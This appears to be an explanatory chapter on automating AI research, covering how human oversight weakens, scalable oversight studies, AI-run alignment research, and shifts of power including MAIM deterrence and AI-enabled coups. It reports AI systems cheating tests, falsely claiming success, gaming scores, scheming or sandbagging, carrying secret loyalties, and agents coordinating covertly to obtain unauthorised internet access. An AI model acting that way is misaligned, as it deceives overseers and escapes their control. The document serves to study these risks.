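Oversight includes reviewing AI's code and experiments, testing new models, and stopping work that has gone wrong. Inside an AI company, it can weaken because there is too much work to review, because reviewers can't tell whether the work is good, or because people lose the skill and opportunity to step in.

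### Too much work to review

Suppose a company produces 100 pieces of research a month and its reviewers can check 50. If AI multiplies the output by 100 and review capacity stays the same, the reviewers will check 50 pieces out of 10,000, and the reviewed share will fall from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

If 1 per cent of the work has a serious flaw, the number of unchecked flawed pieces rises from one every two months to about 100 every month. A random sample of 50 would have only a 40 per cent chance of including any of them. If one of the 10,000 pieces were disastrous, the sample would miss it 99.5 per cent of the time.

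This has begun on a small scale. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. When the company tested the reviewer on old code, it caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. But engineers are merging eight times as much code as in 2024. If the number of serious bugs per line stayed constant, removing a third of them would still leave more than five times as many as before.

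A company can keep up with the volume of work to review by running more AI reviewers on the same chips as its AI researchers. People then have to decide how far to trust the reviewers.

### Work that people can't judge

Adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them can recognise a mistake. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. People are good at recognising a bus in a photograph even without a precise standard, but they are much worse at judging how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one.

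Safety research depends heavily on judgement. Someone trying to make a model more capable can usually train it and look at the score. But nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so safety researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and have to judge how much these reveal about the behaviour they care about.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors of judgement to be harder to find than people's. Training AI on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some of AI's mistakes are also unlike human ones. For example, an AI doing research might give a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. Current systems already misreport their work when tasks get too hard. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely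 claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. Those cases were easy to catch because the testers knew that no honest solution existed.

Studies that are each sound can together lead to a badly wrong conclusion. Suppose a safety team begins with even odds that a new model is scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. Ten studies then each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one study, which would leave the chance at about 33 per cent. AI researchers that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and checking their studies one at a time would not reveal the problem.

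Human oversight can fail even if no AI sabotages it. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming, and still conclude that these systems could produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous model is safe.

### Losing the skill and the chance to step in

The loss of expertise that Chan and colleagues warn of would probably happen gradually. Researchers learn to spot a bad experiment partly by running bad experiments, and a company where AI runs every experiment has no obvious way to train the next generation of reviewers. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only anecdotes, from people who learned their skills before AI took over the work.

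Opportunities to intervene could disappear faster. A person who runs every experiment can stop after any of them, but would have only one chance to stop a month-long plan if their role were just to approve it. Companies also have a reason to reduce those chances. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected people to become the bottleneck once AI could run whole research cycles, and predicted that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

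As research speeds up, a company gives up more progress each time it uses one of the remaining opportunities for oversight. If research goes ten times as fast as today, a company that pauses for six weeks to investigate a strange test result gives up more than a year's worth of progress at today's pace. Managers who would agree to the pause now might refuse it then, particularly if a rival were close behind.

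### How flaws pass from one generation to the next

A flaw in an AI that does AI research can spread to its successors, because the AI writes their training code, produces some of their training data and helps design the tests they have to pass. Ord points out that recursive self-improvement could let a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupt every later one. Flaws could also spread unintentionally. Anthropic considers it possible that the rare misalignment in today's models will become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors, until people lose control.

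Whether flaws build up depends on how often developers remove them. Suppose each generation has a 5 per cent chance of acquiring a serious hidden flaw, and that all later generations inherit it. After ten generations, the chance that the current model has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, and it keeps rising. If developers find and remove an inherited flaw half the time in each generation, the chance levels off at about 9 per cent. If they succeed only 5 per cent of the time, it climbs towards 50 per cent.

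These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the removal rate matters so much. Automation could also lower this rate more than it worsens the other numbers, since a flawed model may be helping to write the tests meant to expose the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that once AI designs the measures of safety as well as the methods, a fault in one measure affects all the research that tries to improve the score.

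In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes. For decades, physicists believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, and they abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. Safety researchers may not get the same chance to correct their mistakes, because they might learn that a model was unsafe only when it causes a catastrophe.

Faster progress also leaves less time to learn from models of intermediate ability. If a company now replaces its best model every four months, then at ten times the pace it could release ten models in that time and use each for about twelve days, or release one that is as large an advance as all ten. Either way, as Ord argues about larger jumps, society would have little chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do before much more powerful ones replace them.

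### Using AI to supervise AI

The main proposal for dealing with this is scalable oversight, in which people, usually with help from AI, supervise AI more capable than they are. One method breaks a hard question into easier ones that people or trusted AI can check. In another, two AI systems debate a question and a person judges the debate.

It is unclear how far such help can go. In the April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith imagines a large team of casual online workers evaluating new research in string theory. Splitting the task into small pieces and listening to AIs debate it would probably not be enough. Physicists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman string theory.

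Researchers can study a version of the problem now by using a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a weak model label examples and then trained a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

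If the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, the student gets 75 per cent, and the student would have got 90 per cent with correct labels, the PGR is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. A student can outdo its teacher because it may already have the relevant ability, and the labels only have to show which task to do. But it can also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes, especially if they follow a pattern.

GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks when it was trained on labels from a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2, using a method that encouraged it to trust its own answers when it disagreed with its teacher. It needed this method to do so well. On the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary training on the weaker model's labels usually closed only about a tenth of the performance gap between the two models. The second result is more worrying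 for oversight because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap between a weak overseer and a stronger system grows. They modelled oversight as a game between the two and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess. They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more points at which oversight can fail. If each of five steps independently worked 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain would work only 59 per cent of the time.

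For a total gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger chess player would be expected to score about 91 per cent, they estimated these success rates for the overseers:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. Simplified games are weak evidence about what a company could achieve with several methods at once, and the models are now old. But the spread from 9 to 52 per cent is a good reason not to assume a method that works for one kind of task will work for another.

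Bowkis and colleagues identify a problem that better debaters would not solve. People can judge the small questions correctly and still struggle to combine the answers. Most methods assume that combining them is easy, which is reasonable for a mathematical proof, where each step either holds or doesn't. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain judgements that may all be wrong for the same reason, like the ten studies above. The researchers know of no existing method that deals with this satisfactorily.

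### AI that does safety research

AI can also do safety research, and two studies from 2026 tested how well. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April), describes the experiment in which Claude agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap.

The teacher model had half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the student had four billion. Both had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked in parallel for five days and shared their findings and code. They made faster progress when each started from a different research direction. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

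The researchers then tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and programming problems. The best one worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it improved the score by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not set it up well, so the idea may still work on large models.

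The 97 per cent figure also needs some discounting, because the agents could submit answers to the final test as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well. They also found ways that none of the researchers had predicted to raise their scores without solving the intended problem. In the mathematics task, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one.

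The August study was broader and better protected against this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known faults to fix in small models, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information. (The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.)

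For each fault, five agents read the existing research, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each method was used to train the model for about half an hour on one chip. The agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five tests at once, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

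The best-scoring methods reduced all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with these methods did better than untrained models in almost all of a separate set of simulated conversations, so the training didn't just teach them to pass particular tests.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method and submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had one attempt each and could not revise it after seeing the result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study shows that the agents can try many methods at a cost of about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers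 received, but it doesn't show that the agents have better ideas.

A smaller experiment is closer to what oversight during the transition would require, because the AI doing the research was slightly less capable than the model it was trying to fix. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best gave the model an alignment score of 65 per cent using around 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The result is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten faults Sonnet was trying to fix.

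Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, and none of the methods they reported depended on it. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. But copies of Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed suspected cheating, so the true rate could be higher if they shared a blind spot.

Neither study tests whether people can supervise AI whose work they can't judge. In both, people had a reliable way to score the answers. A test for flattery works because people know which answers are flattery, and PGR can be calculated only when somebody has the correct labels. For a superhuman student, there might be no correct labels to check its answers against. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended research, and they did not test whether the fixes last through long further training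 on other tasks.

### Whether early AGI should take over safety research

These results still matter a great deal to Carlsmith's plan, which is to build AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best people and then use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Making superintelligence safe may take an enormous amount of research, and there may be little time for it.
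2. People are too slow and too few to do all of it if AI is meanwhile speeding up the research that makes AI more capable.
3. AI at the level of the best human researchers is no harder to make safe than superintelligence. If people could make superintelligence safe on their own, they could make this helper safe too.
4. The helper could then do much more research, much faster, and might succeed where people alone would fail.

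Step 3 is central to the argument, and it seems right, but it shows only that the plan with a helper is at least as promising as the plan without one. Both plans could still fail, and Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously.

The obvious objection is that the plan is circular. People want the helper because they can't do or check all the safety research themselves, but they have to trust the helper before they can rely on work they can't check. A secretly misaligned helper could deliberately do poor research or hold back its best ideas.

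Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check. He distinguishes work with a clear score, ordinary science that experiments can test, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. Much alignment research is of the first two kinds, which people have a good record of judging. Automating a great deal of that research could then produce better ways to judge the conceptual work. People also would not have to hand everything over at once, because they could let the research run, evaluate it as it arrived and intervene only when they found a problem.

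He also notes that people rarely judge work by its content alone. A manager whose review would catch honest mistakes can rely on that review if she has other evidence that an employee isn't hiding bugs. With AI, some of that evidence could come from how it behaves on easier tasks. Developers could train it on the easiest physics problems, check whether it also does well on harder ones, and use the result to estimate how it would do on problems too hard for them to mark.

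This would not work on a scheming AI, which could behave well on exactly the tasks that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it is enough even if the AI isn't scheming. For instance, an AI trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests may become very accurate without learning whether the tests measure honesty. To check directly whether it has learned this, people would have to judge its answers to that harder question, which they can't do. The researchers suggest studying problems that experts can judge but other people can't, to see which methods let the non-experts reach the right answer.

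People can also check the reasoning that current models write out before they answer. According to Bowkis and colleagues, misalignment in today's models is often easy to catch because the models' intentions appear in this reasoning, which also helped to reveal the cheating in the August study. But Chan and colleagues write that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, citing the safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents had already acted far outside their assigned tasks. If people are losing this way of checking AI's intentions, Carlsmith's plan has to rely more on judging the work itself, where people are weakest.

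### Whether safety research can keep pace

AI will speed up safety research as well as capabilities research, so it matters which gains more. Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on the gain from automating part of a job, gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose AI could instantly do 95 per cent of capabilities research but only 80 per cent of safety research, because more of it depends on human judgement. Capabilities research would go 20 times as fast and safety research 5 times as fast.

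Slow experiments could widen the difference. Agents in the August study could try roughly 150 methods per fault because each took about half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect some serious faults to appear only when AI works on its own for days. If each test took three days, five agents would need three months to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

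Some of these problems will also slow down capabilities research. An AI that cheats on its tests or flatters its managers is a poor researcher of any kind, so companies have a strong commercial reason to fix this, which Carlsmith finds somewhat reassuring. But a company can pay to repeat a failed training run, while it might not get a second chance if it is wrongly assured that a model is safe. Companies could also find the solutions only after they have used AI to build much more powerful systems.

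Companies can influence the race by choosing how many chips and staff to give safety research and how fast to let capabilities research go. In the example above, a company that wanted both to advance equally fast would have to run capabilities research at a quarter of its possible speed. It could also try to reduce the share of safety research that people have to do. Cutting that share from 20 to 10 per cent would double the pace of safety research, whereas better AI for the part already automated would add nothing. But the company would be handing some of the hardest judgements to AI, and it would need good evidence that AI makes them well.

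## What happens to power among companies, states and citizens

A company that slows its capabilities research so that safety research can keep up gives its rivals time to overtake it. How much it risks depends on what a lead is worth, and faster progress can make the same lead worth much more.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

Suppose two companies improve their AI at the same pace, with one four months behind the other. The leader then automates its research and starts to move ten times as fast. Four months later, the rival reaches the point where the leader sped up, but the leader is now 40 months ahead, measured at the old pace. Ord expects this widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

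What happens next depends on the rival, and on whether the leader can keep going:

| After the leader speeds up | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays at the old pace | 40 months of progress | 112 months |
| The rival also speeds up tenfold when it reaches the same level | 40 months | 40 months |
| Both speed up, but each returns to the old pace after 80 months' worth of progress | 40 months | 4 months |
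| The rival steals the leader's newest model after six months and has equally good hardware | 40 months | none |

The lead keeps growing only if something, such as a shortage of chips, stops the rival from speeding up too. Otherwise the rival stays four months behind, but each month contains ten times as much progress.

The pace might also keep changing. Suppose both companies follow the worked cases for Jones's equation, with the rival always four months behind. At first, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the rival's. If r (the returns to research effort) is 1.5, that advantage grows to 2.6 times a year after the leader started and about ten times after two years. If r is 0.8, it shrinks to 1.8 times and then 1.7. A fixed lag therefore gives the leader a growing advantage when r is above 1 and a shrinking one when r is below 1.

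The rival could avoid repeating some of the leader's work by copying published ideas, paying to use the leader's AI or stealing it. But the leader can stop publishing and selling access, and many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. The rival could still steal the model, but it wouldn't get the leader's chips. With a tenth of the hardware, it could run only a tenth as many automated researchers. Because of crowding, its progress would slow by less than that. If λ is 0.4, a tenth of the workforce makes progress 40 per cent as fast.

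### How far behind the followers are now

The easiest way to catch up is to download a model. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. Between January and late May 2026, the best of these open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The average lag between 2023 and October 2025 was three months.

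For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models because they can pass with a slightly lower score. If they had to score higher, the lag would be six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

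The true lag is probably longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising the public scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. For cyber skills alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months.

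Epoch's general estimate also leaves out closed models that companies have not released. If a company used its best AI only for its own research, the measured lag could stay at four months while the real one grew to years' worth of progress. The estimate does not compare the leading companies with one another or the United States with China, and it does not cover who has the chips to run millions of copies.

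In the rough calculation based on Anthropic's figures, each point raised research effort by 4 to 9 per cent, so an 8-point lead would multiply it by 1.4 to 2. That is a useful advantage over someone who has only open models, but far less than a tenfold one.

### What a lead has to be turned into

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination, even if everyone else combined against it. An actor with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world, though historians can argue about whether it could have.

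To overpower its rivals, the company or state with the most capable AI would have to use it to gain another form of power, such as military strength, before they caught up.

Cyber attacks probably take the least time to prepare, because they need no factories. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They also describe how, before the hack of Hugging Face in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and obtained unauthorised internet access. The incident is good evidence that AI can carry out attacks. It is weaker evidence that a military could direct them, because the agents chose a target that nobody had given them.

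New weapons take longer to deploy than cyber attacks. Suppose the leader's AI designs a missile defence in a week, but building it takes two years. A rival four months behind could have a similar design about twenty months before the system is finished. The leader might use cyber attacks to hold the rival back until then.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a state with AGI still won't be able to safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly everything on its first attempt, without having tested the whole plan. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect key systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon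 also doesn't expect a perfect defence against nuclear attack. In his view, even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

This seems right for the next few years, but it is less certain once AI can do decades' worth of military research in a few years. Nuclear deterrence also protects only countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally that does, so most countries could lose their independence even if no one solves Fearon's problem.

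Industrial power depends on how fast the physical economy grows. If output doubled every year, a four-month lead would give the leader 26 per cent more output than its rival. If it doubled every month, the leader would have 16 times as much. Monthly doubling would require factories that build more factories far faster than anyone has managed.

Persuasion needs even less equipment than hacking. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with privileged access to the best AI could use it to influence key decision-makers. But ministers and generals work with people who disagree with them, and they might have AI advisers too. A group that had the best AI and relied on persuasion would have to keep persuading people after everyone knew what it was doing.

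In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that any of this would add up to a decisive advantage. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so that no single moment gives one country absolute dominance. Many of its benefits would also take years to appear, because scientists have to confirm discoveries and factories have to make products. His point about factories is strong, but the one about small steps depends on the speed of the transition, since at ten times today's pace, ten years of small steps would take one year. A lead in only some fields could also be decisive if it included cyber weapons.

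### The incentive to strike first

A government doesn't need to know that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage to consider attacking. It only has to think this likely enough. Suppose a strike on the rival's AI project would succeed with probability s, the rival would otherwise gain a decisive advantage with probability p, and that advantage would cost the government D. A strike costs C, including any retaliation. On a crude calculation, striking looks worthwhile if

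s × p × D > C

If domination would be ten times as bad as the harm from the strike, a strike certain to work looks worthwhile once p is above 10 per cent. If the strike has an even chance of working, the threshold is 20 per cent. If it has a one in ten chance, the government would never want to strike.

The p in this formula is a belief, and it could be badly wrong. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, stresses that leaders act on what they expect AI to do, whatever it can really do. A rival might attack because it fears a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is impossible. Mueller suggests three ways to prevent the rival's attack. Protecting AI facilities lowers s, threatening retaliation raises C, and reassuring the rival lowers p. Threats deter sabotage less well than missile attacks, because the victim of sabotage may not know whom to punish.

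Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to make this stand-off stable in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state that builds superintelligence may lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control, which endangers its rivals. The rivals will therefore want to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by covertly degrading training runs or physically damaging the data centres. If every state knows this, none will try for a monopoly. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. They combine it with efforts to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI away from terrorists and to stay competitive.

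One attraction of deterrence is that it slows both sides, whereas a race speeds both up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point, but predicts that deterrence would only delay progress.

MAIM depends on states being able to tell how close their rivals are to superintelligence, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal suggests. A software intelligence explosion would be especially hard to detect because the hardware would stay the same. A data centre running a thousand times as many automated researchers might look the same from a satellite as it did the month before.

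Even a government with good intelligence would have to decide when to attack, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold. He also finds the threat of an attack hard to believe, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack, which gives countries a reason to hurry.

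His most fundamental criticism is of the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, neither side gained by striking first because the other could still retaliate, whereas under MAIM each side must be ready to strike first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for ambiguous signs of danger.

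Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the aim should be to make those threats more stable. This makes MAIM more convincing as a prediction than as a policy. States may well sabotage one another's AI projects, but they may not do so at the right moment or stop after one attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists the proposal's main points, starting with the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. If Fearon is right, that claim is false between nuclear powers, and the best response to a rival's lead might be to avoid violence.

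Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that both hide, disperse and protect their systems so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning the race or limiting its speed. In the formula, both approaches work mainly by lowering s. But *Against racing to AGI* points out that relying on protection is risky while states still threaten one another, because if AI projects become very hard to hack or sabotage, a state that wants to stop one may be able to do so only with missiles.

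Researchers also disagree about whether speed itself makes war more likely. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which governments misjudge one another's abilities, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes companies and states cut corners, and that the consequences get worse as AI improves. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but countries that fear falling behind have good reasons for secrecy.

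### Seizing power at home

Taking over a single country doesn't require defeating foreign armies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to do it, a danger that exists even if the AI has no aims of its own.

1. **Taking power has required many people.** Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run the government and police have to enforce its rules. Any of them can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.
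2. **AI could do their jobs.** It could operate weapons, break into computers, watch for opposition and run ministries. Once it can do enough of this work, a refusal by people matters much less.
3. **Someone decides whom the AI obeys.** A head of state might openly order that military AI follow the president and not the law. An executive or engineer without that authority could instead give the AI a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally until the right moment.
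4. **A few people may have the best AI to themselves.** If one project pulls far ahead, its leaders could use superhuman help with strategy, weapons and hacking while everyone else relies on much weaker systems.

A plot is also easier to keep secret when fewer people are involved. If each participant has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot with 1,000 participants has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret, while one with 20 has an 82 per cent chance. Using AI for the other 980 jobs would remove most of the risk of exposure, unless the AI was willing to report the plot.

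The third and fourth steps matter differently to different plotters. A president already commands the army and may only need AI that obeys without question. The head of an AI company, who has no army, would need a secret loyalty in systems the state uses, or abilities that nobody else has. An intelligence explosion would help with both, because it widens the gap between the company's AI and everyone else's, and because a secretly loyal AI could pass its loyalty on to the successors it helps build.

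*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes safeguards that address these steps fairly directly. It recommends that developers and governments adopt rules against using AI to seize power, including a rule that AI in government and the armed forces must follow the law and not serve one individual. They should enforce the rules technically by searching models for secret loyalties, protecting the models from tampering and monitoring how even senior staff use them. They should also share access to advanced AI among several bodies that can check one another, and be open about what the systems can do.

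Sharing access may be the most robust of these measures. A legislature or court with AI as good as the executive's can use it to examine what the executive is doing, whereas a rule depends on whoever enforces it. The problems of oversight are worse when searching for secret loyalties, because the people who built in the loyalty may help design the tests.

The first safeguard, AI that refuses unlawful orders, would restore part of the protection that disobedient soldiers used to provide. But the AI would have to disobey its commanders based on its own judgement about the law, which conflicts with safety researchers' efforts to make AI that lets people correct it. A narrow rule, under which AI refuses to help but never resists being switched off, avoids some of this conflict, but a commander could then switch off the AI that refused and look for one that would obey.

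### When nobody needs the workers

Citizens can lose power without a coup. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, and companies need workers, which gives people bargaining power. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Their threat would have been much weaker if AI could have done their jobs.

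Suppose half of a country's workers go on strike. If people do all the work, output falls by about half. If AI does 90 per cent of the work, and the work left to people is no more important than average, output falls by only 5 per cent.

But the remaining tenth might be essential. If production can't do without it, half of the people doing it could still stop half of production. Automation might therefore give some workers more leverage for a while, just as it makes the remaining human tasks the bottleneck in AI research. They would lose that leverage quickly once AI could do the last essential tasks. The workers who had it would also be a shrinking group, and engineers who keep data centres running don't necessarily want the same things as people who have lost their jobs.

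A government that relies on taxes from wages benefits when its people are healthy, educated and employed. If most of its revenue came from a few companies running AI, it would have more reason to please those companies. Some oil-rich states already get much of their revenue without taxing people's work, and many of them are autocracies. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. If the comparison holds, it matters a lot whether people secure their rights while governments still need the taxes from their work.

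People who lose economic leverage would still have votes, courts and property. Politicians would need their votes to win elections whether or not they work, and those who own shares in AI companies could become richer as wages fell. But these protections depend on officials counting the votes and enforcing court judgments. In the past, a government that ignored votes or judgments had to worry about strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who sided with protesters. Chan and colleagues expect automation of key state functions to reduce this need for people's cooperation. Citizens may also find it harder to act together. Fearon counts AI campaigns that undermine social cohesion among the main threats to national security.

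It is hard to say how far this would go. No society has ever had an economy that didn't need most people's work, so there is little evidence about whether voting rights can survive in one.

### What could keep power in balance

The simplest counterweight is diffusion, the spread of capable AI to many people and organisations. There is some evidence that this is happening. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's closed models so profitable. If that continues, a journalist, a small country or an opposition party could use AI nearly as capable as the government's.

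At today's pace, a four-month lag would preserve much of the balance of power. If progress were ten times faster, the same lag would leave followers with AI the equivalent of more than three years behind at today's pace, and they would still need hardware to run it. Diffusion therefore protects people best in a slow transition, when they have the least to fear from a sudden lead. It could still help in a fast transition if companies gave courts, auditors and rival branches of government the models they used themselves, without waiting for open developers to catch up.

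Spreading AI widely also gives more people the ability to do harm with it. Fearon sees a greater danger in AGI helping individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons than in AGI starting a war between great powers. If a thousand owners had roughly equal AI, it would be hard for any one of them to conquer the world, but any of them could release a virus.

Whether diffusion makes people safer therefore depends on what the technology does. In cyber security, Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. Defenders might even benefit from the lag of open models, because they would have about half a year to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers got similar skills for free. That only works if defenders have access to the closed models and install the fixes. Defence is harder in biology. AI could speed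 up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

Governments could respond by developing defensive technology first and sharing it more freely than other technology. Better protection for power stations, faster vaccine production and secure communications make people harder to attack or coerce, and give their owner little power over anyone else. Chan and colleagues note that progress in areas where defence has the advantage could make the world more stable. But few technologies are purely defensive. A missile shield, for example, protects a country from attack and also lets it attack others with less fear of retaliation.

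Competition among AI companies could help as well. If several have similar abilities, each can expose the others' abuses. A government can also buy from more than one, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI doesn't affect the whole army. A merger or a national project that combined the leading companies would remove that check, even if it made the remaining project easier to supervise. But competition also pushes companies to cut corners on safety, as Brundage warns, and it does little for citizens' bargaining power, because companies competing for customers and contracts would all still have the same reason to replace their workers.

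## Why the results could last, and whose welfare they would settle

A shift of power settles the future only if people can't reverse it later. In the past, they usually could. Dictators died, empires lost wars, and companies that dominated one technology missed the next. Some argue that the transition is different because it would force people to make many far-reaching decisions within a few years, and because AI could remove some of the ordinary reasons why decisions don't last.

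### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that advanced AI would probably bring a century's worth of progress across all of science and technology, not just AI, in less than a decade. That decade would start soon after AI systems can collectively do almost all the cognitive work in research.

To find out how much research effort this would take, they apply Jones's equation to the technology of the whole economy. The exponents λ and β again allow for crowding and for ideas getting harder to find. The calculation goes like this:

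1. Estimates for the period from 1930 to 2015 suggest a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4.
2. Research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. In the long run, this makes technology grow by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year.
3. A century in a decade means ten times that pace. Because of crowding, reaching it immediately takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times as much effort.
4. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so effort then has to grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up the pace. Over ten years this is another factor of 1.4^10, or about 29.
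5. Altogether, effort has to rise about 620-fold.

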